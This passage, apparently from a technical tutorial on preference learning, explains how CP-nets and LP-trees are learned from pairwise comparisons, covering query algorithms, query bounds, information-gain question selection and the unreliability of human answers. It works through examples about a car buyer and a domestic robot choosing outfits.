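The effect is small but visible in Liu and Truszczynski's results. On the mammography data, where the learner had only 554 training comparisons, letting the order of importance vary while keeping the preferred values fixed lowered accuracy from 88.2% to about 87%. They also blame overfitting when the exact learner predicts worse than the greedy one, as its forests do on the car data.

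Several measures keep trees small. Liu and Truszczynski's learner stops when it runs out of comparisons, and in one version each table may depend on at most one other attribute. Bräuning and Hüllermeier let at most two attributes share a node, and they leave a better way of controlling complexity to future work. A program can also prune a tree after fitting by removing a node or a condition and testing the smaller tree on held-out comparisons. It keeps the change if accuracy does not fall. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin, in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, finish with a pruning pass, although their learner uses only past purchases.

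The minimum description length principle builds the same caution into the fitting. It favours the model that minimises the combined length of the model's description and the data's description given the model. An extra parent in a CP-net is therefore worth adding only if it shortens the description of the choices by more than the rows it adds lengthen the description of the model. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks: An Approach Based on the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2024) applies this to a car maker's sales history and proves that the learning problem is NP-complete. It appears to present the most recent method for learning CP-nets.

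Work on comparisons in 2026 has concentrated on other models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies the popular Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score and makes the probability of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) is closer to the aims of qualitative models. It takes a neural network that compares pairs and uses ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples, to find readable rules that approximate the network's output. Unlike a correction to an LP-tree, a buyer's correction to one of these rules does not change the model that makes the predictions.

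## Choosing which pairs to ask about

The car buyer's eight comparisons left two trees that fit equally well. Another comparison can decide between them only if they order the pair differently. A program that chooses its own questions can ask about such a pair immediately instead of waiting for it to come up.

### Membership and equivalence queries

Research on this subject uses two kinds of question from the computer scientist Dana Angluin's theory of learning by queries. A membership query asks whether the person prefers one given option to another. A "no" answer can mean that they prefer the other option or that they have no preference, so a program that allows for both possibilities has to ask in each direction. A comparison query that accepts "neither" as an answer replaces both questions. An equivalence query presents a whole model and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the person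 has to give a counterexample, a pair of options that the model gets wrong.

People cannot answer an equivalence query directly. To approve a CP-net over 16 binary attributes, a buyer would have to check 524,288 swaps or understand the rules well enough to see everything they imply. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, consider it unreasonable to expect this of online shoppers. In the only practical applications they know of, a program answers the query, for example by checking a guess about how a piece of software behaves.

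Koriche and Zanuttini avoid the problem by using the model until it fails. A program with a stored set of comparisons can go through them until one contradicts its current CP-net, and a program that observes someone's behaviour can wait for a choice that does. In both cases, the worst-case number of equivalence queries is also an upper limit on how many times the model will fail.

Alanazi and colleagues doubt that this works in practice. They argue that a shop has to find the best product for a customer, whereas an equivalence query tests predictions about any two products, including pairs that no customer would compare. The objection holds for the answer "yes", because a customer who buys the car at the top of the list has not confirmed the rest of the model. But the algorithm learns only from counterexamples, and choices can supply those if they reflect what the person prefers. Pairs that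 don't come up stay untested, which does little harm if they don't come up later either.

### Finding a missing parent by halving

Koriche and Zanuttini's main algorithm learns CP-nets without loops over binary attributes. It starts with no rules and changes the net whenever a swap contradicts it:

1. If the net has no rule that produces the person's choice, the program adds one. The condition of the new rule consists of the values that the attribute's known parents have in that swap. The program stores the swap with the rule.
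2. If the net also has a rule that predicts the opposite choice, the attribute must have a parent that is missing from the net, and the program searches for it.
3. The program adds the new parent to the condition of every rule for that attribute, using the parent's value in the swap stored with each rule.

A counterexample can also show that the person has no preference where the net has a rule. In that case the program goes straight to the search.

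The search starts from two situations, A from the stored swap and B from the counterexample, in which the person's preference about the same attribute differs. The program creates a third situation, with the first half of the attributes set as in A and the rest as in B, and asks for the preference there. If the person answers as in A, changing the first half from B's values to A's was enough to change the preference, so that half contains a parent. If the person answers as in B, the second half contains one. The program then splits that half in the same way until only one attribute remains.

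Let N be the smallest CP-net that represents the person's preferences, |N| its number of rules plus its number of arrows, e its number of arrows, and n the number of attributes. The algorithm finds N with at most |N| + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Every counterexample reveals at least one rule or arrow of N, so there are at most |N| counterexamples, and the extra equivalence query gets the answer "yes". Each search finds one arrow with at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. If the number of attributes doubles but the person's preferences stay the same, each arrow takes one more membership query to find.

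### The evening-dress case

In Koriche and Zanuttini's example, a domestic robot lays out Susan's outfits for evening ceremonies. An outfit has six binary attributes: coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes. Susan cares only about the jacket, trousers and shirt. She prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white shirt if they aren't.

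The net has one rule for the jacket, one for the trousers and four for the shirt, with arrows from jacket and trousers to shirt. That makes 6 rules and 2 arrows, so |N| = 8. The robot needs at most 8 + 1 = 9 equivalence queries and 2 × ⌈log₂ 6⌉ = 2 × 3 = 6 membership queries.

Susan has no time to inspect the whole outfit, so if she dislikes it she changes one item, which gives the robot a swap. Suppose the robot has already learned that she prefers a black jacket. On the first evening the white trousers are in the wash, so the robot lays out a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. Susan changes the white shirt for a red one. The robot has no rule about shirts, so it adds "red ≻ white". On the next occasion the black trousers are in the wash, so the robot lays out a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Susan changes the red shirt for a white one.

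The shirt must therefore have a parent. The following morning the robot asks Susan which shirt she prefers with the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the trousers and shoes from the second. She still prefers white, so the coat, hat and jacket don't explain the change. The robot then asks again with the trousers from the first evening as well. Now she prefers red, so two questions have shown that the trousers are a parent.

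The example ends there, but the rest follows in the same way. Susan has to change her clothes three more times: once to reveal the rule for trousers, once to reveal that the jacket is also a parent of the shirt, and once to fill the last row of the shirt's table. Identifying the jacket as a parent takes three questions, which brings the total to five. Including the change for the jacket rule, the robot needs to see Susan change six times, because each change adds one of the six rules. The limit of eight counterexamples allows for some that reveal a parent without adding a rule.

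The search can also skip any attribute that has the same value in both situations, since that attribute can't explain the difference. If Susan's coat, hat, jacket and shoes had been the same on both evenings, the robot could have inferred without asking that the trousers explained the difference.

Two real products usually differ in several attributes, so a choice between them doesn't show which attribute was decisive. Koriche and Zanuttini have another algorithm for such choices, but it works only for nets in which each attribute has at most one parent. In their flight-booking example, Susan picks the second flight on the robot's list instead of the first, and the two differ in ticket class and time of day. For each of these attributes, the robot has to ask four questions to find out whether her preference varies and three more to find the parent. One booking therefore leads to 14 questions,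 nearly three times as many as the robot needed to learn all of Susan's taste in evening dress.

### Why counterexamples alone are not enough

In general, the robot cannot learn Susan's preferences from her changes of clothes without asking her anything. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no algorithm can identify every CP-net without loops from a polynomial number of equivalence queries alone, even if all the counterexamples are swaps.

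A car with many features shows why. Suppose a buyer wants a sunroof only if the car has ten particular features out of 1,023. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, and the program doesn't know which is right. The proof assumes the least helpful counterexamples possible. If the program's net never recommends a sunroof, the buyer points to a car with all 1,023 features and says it should have one. That would be true whichever ten features mattered, so the program learns nothing about them. If the net does recommend a sunroof in some cars, the buyer picks one of those cars that has only 20 of the features and rejects the sunroof. Such a car exists as long as the net has no more than about a million rules, because the net's recommendation about the sunroof can then depend on at most 20 features. This rules out only the 184,756 sets of ten that lie entirely within those 20 features,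 a negligible share of the total.

The program can use membership queries to find the ten features in ten searches of ten questions each. It still needs up to 1,045 equivalence queries, because the sunroof's table has 1,024 rows, but that is feasible.

The result applies to a program that must identify the net exactly, whatever counterexamples it gets. A program that only has to predict most new choices has an easier task. Koriche and Zanuttini point out that if the net's tables have no empty rows, swaps always meet the conditions of Dimopoulos and colleagues' "probably approximately correct" guarantee, so randomly arriving swaps are enough when each attribute has few parents. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) reports a similar contrast for numerical models that add up weighted attributes. If the answers contain no errors,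 a program can learn to predict further answers without choosing the pairs it learns from. It generally has to choose the pairs to recover the weights.

### Learning from membership queries only

Alanazi and colleagues drop equivalence queries. For binary attributes with at most one parent each, their method asks about each attribute twice, once with all the other attributes at their first value and once with them all at their second. If the answers agree, the attribute has no parent. If they differ, a binary search finds the parent.

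The car buyer's net takes seven questions. The two situations for each attribute come from the cheap electric automatic and the expensive petrol manual:

- Price: the buyer prefers low in an electric automatic and in a petrol manual, so price has no parent.
- Fuel: the buyer prefers electric in a cheap automatic and in an expensive manual, so fuel has no parent.
- Gearbox: the buyer prefers an automatic in a cheap electric car and a manual in an expensive petrol car, so gearbox has a parent. In a cheap petrol car the buyer prefers a manual, so the parent is fuel.

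These answers determine the whole net, so no one needs to confirm it. In general the method takes at most 2n + e log₂ n questions. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm for such nets starts with four questions per attribute instead of two and also needs counterexamples.

If attributes may have two parents, two situations are no longer enough. The program needs a set of situations in which any two of the other attributes show all four combinations of their values, so that it tests every row of the table whichever two attributes are the parents. With three other attributes, whose values are written as 0 and 1, four of the eight possible situations are enough, namely 000, 101, 011 and 110. With five other attributes, six of the 32 possible situations are enough.

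The price of the method is that it has to ask about every attribute, including those the person doesn't care about. Susan's coat, hat and shoes have no rules, and the only way to establish that by membership queries is to ask about each of them in every situation, in both directions. With six situations for each of six attributes, that makes 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 yes-or-no questions before any search begins, or 36 if she can answer "neither". Half of them are about her coat, hat and shoes. The gap widens if the wardrobe has more attributes and Susan's preferences stay the same:

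| Type of question | 6 attributes | 1,000 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Koriche and Zanuttini: equivalence queries | at most 9 | at most 9 |
| Koriche and Zanuttini: membership queries | at most 6 | at most 20 |
| Membership queries only, worst case | at least 72 | at least 8,000 |

### The fewest questions possible

The last row of the table comes from the teaching dimension, so it applies to every method that uses only membership queries about swaps. A teacher who knows the person's preferences could show the program a set of comparisons, with their answers, that only one net fits. The teaching dimension is the number of comparisons the teacher needs for the hardest net of a given type. A program that asks its own questions needs at least as many in the worst case, because the answers it gets must also rule out every other net. For nets that may have empty rows, the hardest case is a person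 with no preferences.

For three binary attributes with at most one parent each and no empty rows, the teaching dimension is 6, so the seven questions about the car are only one more than the minimum. Without the limit on parents, the teaching dimension rises to 12, and the program may have to ask about every possible swap, however carefully it chooses them.

The VC dimension of a type of model is the largest number of pairs for which every combination of answers fits some model of that type. A program that uses both kinds of query needs at least log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 times that many queries. Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of CP-nets without loops over n binary attributes is 2ⁿ − 1, the same figure that Booth and colleagues found for conditional LP-trees. With 16 attributes, any such program therefore needs at least 27,200 queries to learn some nets.

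Limiting the number of parents per attribute greatly reduces the number of queries needed. With 16 attributes and at most two parents each, the guaranteed minimum is 25 queries, and Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm never needs more than 205. The best possible method lies between these figures. Alanazi and colleagues found an error in Koriche and Zanuttini's estimate of the VC dimension, which holds only if the number of parents is much smaller than the number of attributes, but the algorithm is still close to optimal. All these query counts assume that every answer is correct.

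### Questions about pairs that differ in several attributes

In *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith allow questions about any two options because they think this is closer to the decisions people make. Their program first asks for a general preference about each attribute, such as "In general, do you prefer a red guitar or a gold one?" Then, for each attribute in turn, it asks about random pairs that differ in that attribute and agree on the attributes it has already settled. It looks for the smallest set of parents that fits all the answers so far, and accepts that set once the number of relevant comparisons reaches a threshold. If no set of parents fits, the attribute keeps its general preference.

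In their simulations, they generated random CP-nets, used each one to answer the learner's questions in place of a person, and then compared the learned net with the original on pairs that the original could order. The table shows averages over 30 trials, using nets with as many arrows as attributes.

| Attributes | Threshold per attribute | Agreed | Disagreed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
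| 10 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 53% | 1% | 46% |

With ten attributes, doubling the threshold made the result worse, almost entirely because the learned nets left more pairs undecided. Guerin and colleagues take the drop as a sign of overfitting. They also used a quick test instead of a full search for an improving sequence, and they note that this test leaves more pairs undecided as nets grow.

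But overfitting would normally produce more wrong predictions, and these became rarer. Each extra comparison may instead give every set of parents another chance to fail, and if they all fail, the attribute is left with its general preference and no parents. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. On generated dense nets with six attributes, reducing the number of parents the learner could use from five to one raised the share of undecided pairs from 0 to 63%, but raised disagreement only from 3% to 5%. When attributes without parents favour different options, the pair is undecided because a CP-net doesn't specify which of those attributes matters more.

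The simulations show that the method can recover preferences that have the form of a CP-net, but not that people can answer the questions. The simulated user could always work out its general preference by counting rows in a table. Guerin and colleagues were also still investigating whether human preferences fit CP-nets at all.

### Choosing the most informative question

Learning an LP-tree requires questions about pairs that differ in several attributes. Swaps, which are pairs that differ in only one attribute, never reveal an order of importance, because every LP-tree ranks the two alternatives by that attribute. Many pairs differ in several attributes, and a program can choose the one with the highest expected information gain.

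The program keeps a set of candidate models and a probability for each. Its uncertainty, measured in bits, is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. For k equally likely candidates, the entropy is log₂ k. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

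Suppose the program has the car buyer's four rules but no information about which attributes matter most. Five LP-trees fit the rules. One puts price first, then fuel, then gearbox. The other four put fuel first, and in each of their two branches, electric and petrol, either price or gearbox can come next. If all five are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

Take the question "cheap electric manual or expensive electric automatic?" Three trees predict the cheap car: the one with price first, and the two with price second in the electric branch. If the buyer picks the cheap car, three candidates remain and the entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.58. If the buyer picks the expensive one, two remain and the entropy is 1. The average is 3/5 × 1.58 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.35 bits, so the expected gain is 2.32 − 1.35 = 0.97 bits. The same calculation for all 28 pairs gives:

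| Pair | Trees that predict the cheap car | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| cheap electric manual, expensive electric automatic | 3 of 5 | 0.97 bits |
| cheap petrol automatic, expensive petrol manual | 3 of 5 | 0.97 bits |
| any cheap petrol car, any expensive electric car (4 pairs) | 1 of 5 | 0.72 bits |
| the other 22 pairs | all trees agree | 0 |

The best question divides the candidates most evenly. This buyer, who puts price first, picks the cheap electric manual, which leaves three trees. If the program then asks about a cheap petrol car and an expensive electric one, the buyer picks the cheap car again, and only the right tree remains. Asking the second question first would have found this tree in one step, but finding a tree takes an average of 2.6 questions over the five trees when the program starts that way, and 2.4 when it starts with the highest-gain pair.

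The best question depends on the starting probabilities. If the tree with price first starts with a probability of 1/2 and each of the others with 1/8, the question about petrol and electric cars becomes the best one, with a gain of 1 bit against 0.81.

With more attributes there are far too many trees to list. A program can instead keep a sample of trees that fit the answers so far, such as an LP-forest, and ask about a pair on which the trees' votes split almost evenly. It can also search only some of the pairs. In one experiment in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024) scored only a random sample of pairs at each step and saw no noticeable loss.

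They also tested information gain, using numerical models to order chest X-rays by age and simulated answers that were sometimes wrong. BALD, a standard method that picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, improved about as fast as their own method at first but then levelled off. They think BALD avoided pairs on which people would often disagree, although a program may need to ask about those pairs several times to get the order right.

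### When to stop

If the program only needs to find the best option, it can stop much earlier. All five trees in the example rank the cheap electric automatic first, so if that car is available, the program doesn't need to ask any of the questions in the table.

In a CP-net, the best option depends on only one row of each table. To dress Susan when all her clothes are clean, the robot needs only three of her six rules: she prefers a black jacket, black trousers and, when both are black, a red shirt.

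A program can check that an option is the best without knowing which attributes are parents of which. It asks, for each attribute, whether changing that attribute alone would be an improvement. If the answer is always no, every attribute without parents has its best value, because the preference over its values doesn't depend on any other attribute. The attributes that depend only on those must then have their best values too, and so on down the net. This argument works for any CP-net without loops or empty rows, and for LP-trees. With 16 binary attributes, 16 answers are enough to confirm that an option is the best of 65,536, whereas finding the best by knockout tournament would take 65,535 comparisons.

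If the options have no attributes to provide structure, learning a full order always takes many comparisons, though not one for every pair. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2012) shows that roughly n times a power of log n well-chosen comparisons are enough to order n options almost as well as possible, even if some of the answers form cycles.

The best option often isn't for sale. Suppose the dealer has only the two expensive electric cars and the two cheap petrol cars left. The buyer's rules already rank the electric automatic above the electric manual, and the petrol manual above the petrol automatic. Asking the buyer to choose between the electric automatic and the petrol manual therefore settles which car to recommend. This question's gain of 0.72 bits is lower than that of the best question in the table, but it is enough to identify the car.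 If the buyer chooses the electric car, four trees still fit, but the recommendation doesn't depend on which is right.

The general rule is to stop asking when every model that still fits the answers ranks the same available option first. If the goal is to learn the full order, the models have to agree on every pair, and then no question has any expected gain. If answers may be wrong, the gain never reaches zero, so the program has to stop when the next question is no longer worth the person's time.

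A model that can find the best option may be useless for ranking the others. Bergström and colleagues note that algorithms designed to find the top few items can be arbitrarily bad at learning the full order. For example, if the recommended car has already been sold, the program may have to ask the buyer to compare more pairs before it can identify the next best.

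## Asking the question and handling unreliable answers

The query counts in the last section assume that the person answers every question correctly. In practice, people who see the same question twice often give different answers. Careful question design prevents some errors, and the program has to allow for the rest.

### Writing a comparison query

Swaps are the easiest queries to answer because the person has to consider only one attribute. But they involve no trade-off, so to learn which attribute matters more, the system must ask about pairs in which at least two attributes conflict, and people like such questions less. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) describes a study by Aloysius and colleagues in which people who had to make explicit trade-offs between attributes accepted the program less readily than people who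 rated each attribute on its own. The people who made trade-offs also found the task harder and thought the program less accurate, although its advice was not necessarily worse.

How consistently people answer seems to depend less on how many attributes differ than on how evenly those attributes conflict. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Answers were steadier when all eight attributes differed but seven favoured the same patient than when only four differed, with two favouring each patient. To learn about the importance of attributes, a program can use pairs with a single conflict, where one attribute favours each option and all the others are equal.

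A query can also offer "no preference" as an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to questions of their own, and 148 of their 821 judgments were "about the same". A form that forced a choice would have recorded all 148 as preferences. But a forced choice always orders the pair, which suits an LP-tree, and it stops people from avoiding hard trade-offs. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) lets listeners answer "no preference", contrary to the ISO 5495 standard for paired comparison, and notes that researchers still debate the effects. A "no preference" option is necessary for a CP-net that may have empty rows. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't compare them" would distinguish indifference from incomparability.

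The program should shuffle which option appears on the left. Otherwise, a buyer who tends to pick the left-hand car will make the same error every time, and it will look like a firm preference. Shuffling the sides makes that buyer's answers contradict each other, which reveals the problem. The program should also shuffle the order of the attributes, since people may give more weight to whatever they read first.

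Wording can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". A car dealer could get the same effect by calling a price difference a discount or a surcharge. People may also read a word differently from the person who wrote it. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both may answer consistently, so asking again won't reveal the misunderstanding.

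Asking more questions gives more information, but people stop answering. In the kidney study, a session of 60 questions took about 22 minutes and participants earned $12 an hour. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. An online shop doesn't pay its customers to answer, so it can probably expect a few dozen answers at most from each.

Hypothetical questions can cover any pair of cars, including cars that nobody sells, which many swaps involve. However, a wrong answer has no consequences for the person. Keswani and colleagues note that their participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and that medical professionals might decide differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came closer to real stakes by using questions that participants had actually asked ChatGPT. A shop can similarly make answers matter to the buyer by using each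 one to decide which cars to show next, and telling the buyer so.

### How often people change their answers

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published surveys in which people choose between two options with random attribute values. The subjects included political candidates, housing developments and climate agreements. Each person answered five questions on a subject, then answered the first one again with the two options swapped left to right. On average, 77% of the repeated answers matched the originals, compared with the 50% expected by chance. None of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

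The longest series of repeats comes from a study of kidney allocation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the sides and the order of the attributes shuffled. Almost everyone favoured the same patient in three of these pairs, but people were divided on the other three. In one of the divisive pairs, one patient would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and the other 20, but the patient who would gain less had waited longer and had an elderly dependent.

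The table shows the results of their larger study alongside the others. In both kidney studies, the repeated pairs came up twice per session.

| Study | People | Repeated after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues | 3,289 | a few moments | 77% matched the first answer |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 | three days | 68% matched the first answer |
| Boerstler and colleagues, one-sided pairs | 52 | up to 10 sessions | over 99% matched the person's usual answer |
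| Boerstler and colleagues, disputed pairs | 52 | up to 10 sessions | 86–88% matched the person's usual answer |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 3 to 5 sessions | 80–94% matched the person's usual answer |

The kidney figures look better than the political survey figures partly because they measure how often people depart from their usual answer, rather than how often two answers to the same question differ. Someone who departs from their usual answer 15% of the time will give two different answers to the same question 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time. Allowing for differences between people, Boerstler and colleagues' disputed pairs correspond to roughly 80% agreement between any two answers, close to the 77% in the political surveys.

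The 68% figure is the least certain, since it comes from ten people and 75 pairs. These people repeated 74% of their "much better" judgments and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could be chance.

People answer simpler questions more consistently. Clayton and colleagues also asked people about pairs of political candidates and about single issues such as the size of government, then repeated all the questions about a week later. Agreement was 79.5% for the pairs of candidates and between 87% and 97% for the single-issue questions, which supports the view that swaps are more reliable than trade-offs. Agreement on complicated pairs was no lower after a week than after a few moments, which suggests that most reversals don't come from people changing their minds over time.

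### Slips, fatigue and changed minds

Few of the reversals seem to be accidental. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on the disputed pairs. Haste doesn't explain the reversals either, since slower answers were no more consistent.

Fatigue and a real change of mind can look the same in a person's choices. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the participants with the steadiest answers relied more and more over the sessions on the attribute they considered most important. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a program should trust the early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should trust the late ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that a program needs people's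 reasons as well. This matters for LP-trees in particular, because someone who increasingly decides by one attribute will look more lexicographic in later sessions.

Asking people for reasons can change their preferences. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation choices, two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependents mattered when they had to explain it. Statistical methods alone don't solve the problem either. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) sets out several tests of whether preferences are stable, but each also depends on an assumption about the noise, such as that it is symmetric.

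Some people have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a study of public opinion in which people gave essentially random answers on some political issues when asked again months later. They also report that answers shift dramatically when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option. They expect preferences to be more stable when one option is clearly better.

### Cycles and third options

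A program can detect some errors without repeating a question, because they make the answers form a cycle. Suppose the buyer ranks car A above B and B above C, and gets each of the three comparisons wrong independently with probability e. The answers form a cycle if only the comparison of A and C is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if only that comparison is right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triples, and random answers produce them in 25%.

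If a person's answers contain many more cycles than their error rate predicts, something other than error is causing some of them. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for this in language models' choices between films by comparing the number of cycles with what coin flips and a fitted error model would produce, and the same comparison works for people.

Cycles can also come from a consistent rule. A buyer might choose the cheaper of two cars unless their prices differ by less than £1,000, and in that case choose the one with the longer range. Suppose three cars cost £30,000, £30,800 and £31,600, and the more expensive ones have longer ranges. The buyer prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. None of these answers is a mistake, and asking again would give the same cycle. An LP-tree always produces a ranking, so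 it must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

A third option can alter the choice between two others. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, give the example of a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. Then a second London trip is added, identical to the first but without the coffee. If 40% now choose London with coffee, adding the inferior trip has made the better London trip more popular. An LP-tree or CP-net can't represent this, because it orders two options the same way regardless of what other options are available.

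Some researchers take such effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences. De Peuter and colleagues instead build on the explanation that people have stable preferences but only a rough idea of how good each option is. People can see more easily that London with coffee is better than London without it, and this comparison raises their estimate of the trip with coffee.

Their models fitted human choices better than a standard model without context effects, but the gains were modest. Log-loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the choices people made, fell by 6% on hotel choices designed to provoke context effects. It fell by 5% on choices between two voting districts, so comparisons between attributes may affect answers even without a third option. On choices between six hypothetical cars, none of their models improved on the standard one by as much as 2%. Asking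 about two cars at a time excludes decoys, which is probably enough protection against context effects for most purposes.

### Two models of error

The simplest error model gives every answer the same probability τ of being wrong. If errors are independent, two answers to the same question agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). Clayton and colleagues solve this for τ. Agreement of 75% means that about 15% of answers are wrong, and the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean that 20% are wrong.

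A constant error rate τ suits qualitative models because it needs no scores. If a tree gets k of m comparisons wrong, the probability of all m answers under the tree is τᵏ(1 − τ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. As long as τ is below one half, this is highest for the tree with the fewest errors. Learners that minimise errors therefore also maximise the probability of the answers, even if their designers never mention an error rate.

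In the Bradley–Terry model, errors are likelier when the options are close in value. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of two options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))), where e ≈ 2.718.

In the car example, the buyer gives 4 points for a low price, 2 for electric fuel and 1 for a suitable gearbox. A cheap petrol automatic scores 4 and an expensive electric automatic scores 3, so the buyer picks the worse car 27% of the time. The error rate falls to 5% with a three-point gap and to 0.1% between the best and worst cars. Swaps aren't always safe under this model, because changing only the gearbox creates a one-point gap, which also gives a 27% error rate.

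How often a person contradicts themselves is also a clue to how strong their preference is, which the ranking leaves out. Raising the 4 points to 400, for example, would nearly eliminate errors about price.

The evidence seems mixed on whether reliability depends on the options shown. Clayton and colleagues found that it hardly depended on which attribute values people saw, except in artificially extreme cases. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how highly each person valued each patient and found that answers to the disputed pairs were less stable when the two values were close. Both findings can hold if pairs that are close for one person are easy for another, because the differences then average out over a survey. A constant error rate would then be adequate for a population, but Bradley–Terry would better predict one buyer's errors.

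### The cost of an error and the value of repetition

Errors do the most damage when each question depends on the previous answer. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, all the answers in a three-question binary search are correct with probability 0.9³ ≈ 73%. For the ten-question searches in the sunroof example, the probability is 35%.

Suppose a program is looking for an attribute's only parent among eight candidates, and the parent is the sixth. The program changes the first four candidates, which should make no difference, but the buyer wrongly says that it does. The program then searches only those four. The buyer correctly says that changing the first two candidates makes no difference and neither does changing the first three, so the program concludes that the fourth is the parent. If the buyer gives only one wrong answer, the search always ends at a candidate next to the point where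 that question divided the list. Checking the two situations that differ only in that candidate is therefore enough to expose the error, provided the buyer doesn't repeat it.

The program can also ask every question several times and take the majority. With an error rate of 20%, a majority of three independent answers is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8% of the time. With the 10% error rate of the binary search, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, so asking each of the three questions three times raises the chance of a search without errors from 73% to 92%. The program can skip the third repetition when the first two answers agree.

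These figures assume independent errors, but one person's repeated answers aren't independent. The buyer may remember the earlier answer, misread the same word again or still be in the same mood. Suppose the buyer misunderstands 10% of questions and answers them wrongly every time, and random slips on the other questions bring the overall error rate to 20%. A majority of three is then wrong 13.1% of the time instead of 10.4%, and more repetitions can't bring the error rate below 10%.

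Persistent errors also make people look more reliable than they are. This buyer would give matching answers 82% of the time, and the constant-rate formula would then give an error rate of 10%, half the true rate. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such one-sided errors in two datasets of people's judgments about AI systems. When they removed the least consistent people, average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, which would be surprising if the errors had cancelled out.

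### Asking about a neighbouring pair instead

A program can often get the same information from a different pair. In the last section, five trees fitted the buyer's rules, and only the one with price first ranked a cheap petrol car above an expensive electric one. If the trees start equally likely and 10% of answers are wrong, the buyer picking the cheap petrol car once raises the price-first tree's probability from 20% to 69%. There are four such pairs of cars, so the program can ask about another one. If the buyer picks the cheap car again, and the errors are independent, the probability rises to 95%.

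Alanazi and colleagues use the same idea to make their method for learning CP-nets from membership queries tolerate bad answers. They assume that an adversary has chosen some swaps in advance, and that the person always answers "I don't know" to these or, in a harsher version, always answers wrongly. Repeating a question would only get the same answer, so the program asks about neighbouring swaps, which involve the same attribute but differ in the value of one other attribute.

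With n binary attributes, each swap has n − 1 neighbours. If the attribute has at most k parents, at most k neighbours change a parent and can have a different true answer. The others must have the same true answer, so the program takes a majority vote. The vote is guaranteed to be right if, for every swap, at most n − 2 − 2k neighbours have missing answers, or at most ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1 have wrong answers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

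With 16 attributes and at most two parents each, a swap has 15 neighbours, and the method tolerates 10 missing answers or 4 wrong ones among them. If 10 are missing, five answers remain, and at most two of those can point the wrong way. The method doesn't work for the three-attribute car because it requires n > 2k + 2.

Missing answers take little extra work to handle, since the program consults the neighbours only when someone says "I don't know". Wrong answers look the same as right ones, so the program has to replace every question with a vote. For a net over 16 attributes with at most one parent each, voting raises the maximum number of questions from 92 to 1,380, which would take nearly four hours at ten seconds each.

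No method can handle every pattern of bad answers. If every swap that a table row covers is corrupted, the program cannot learn that row. When an attribute depends on all the others, each row covers a single swap, so one missing answer makes exact learning impossible.

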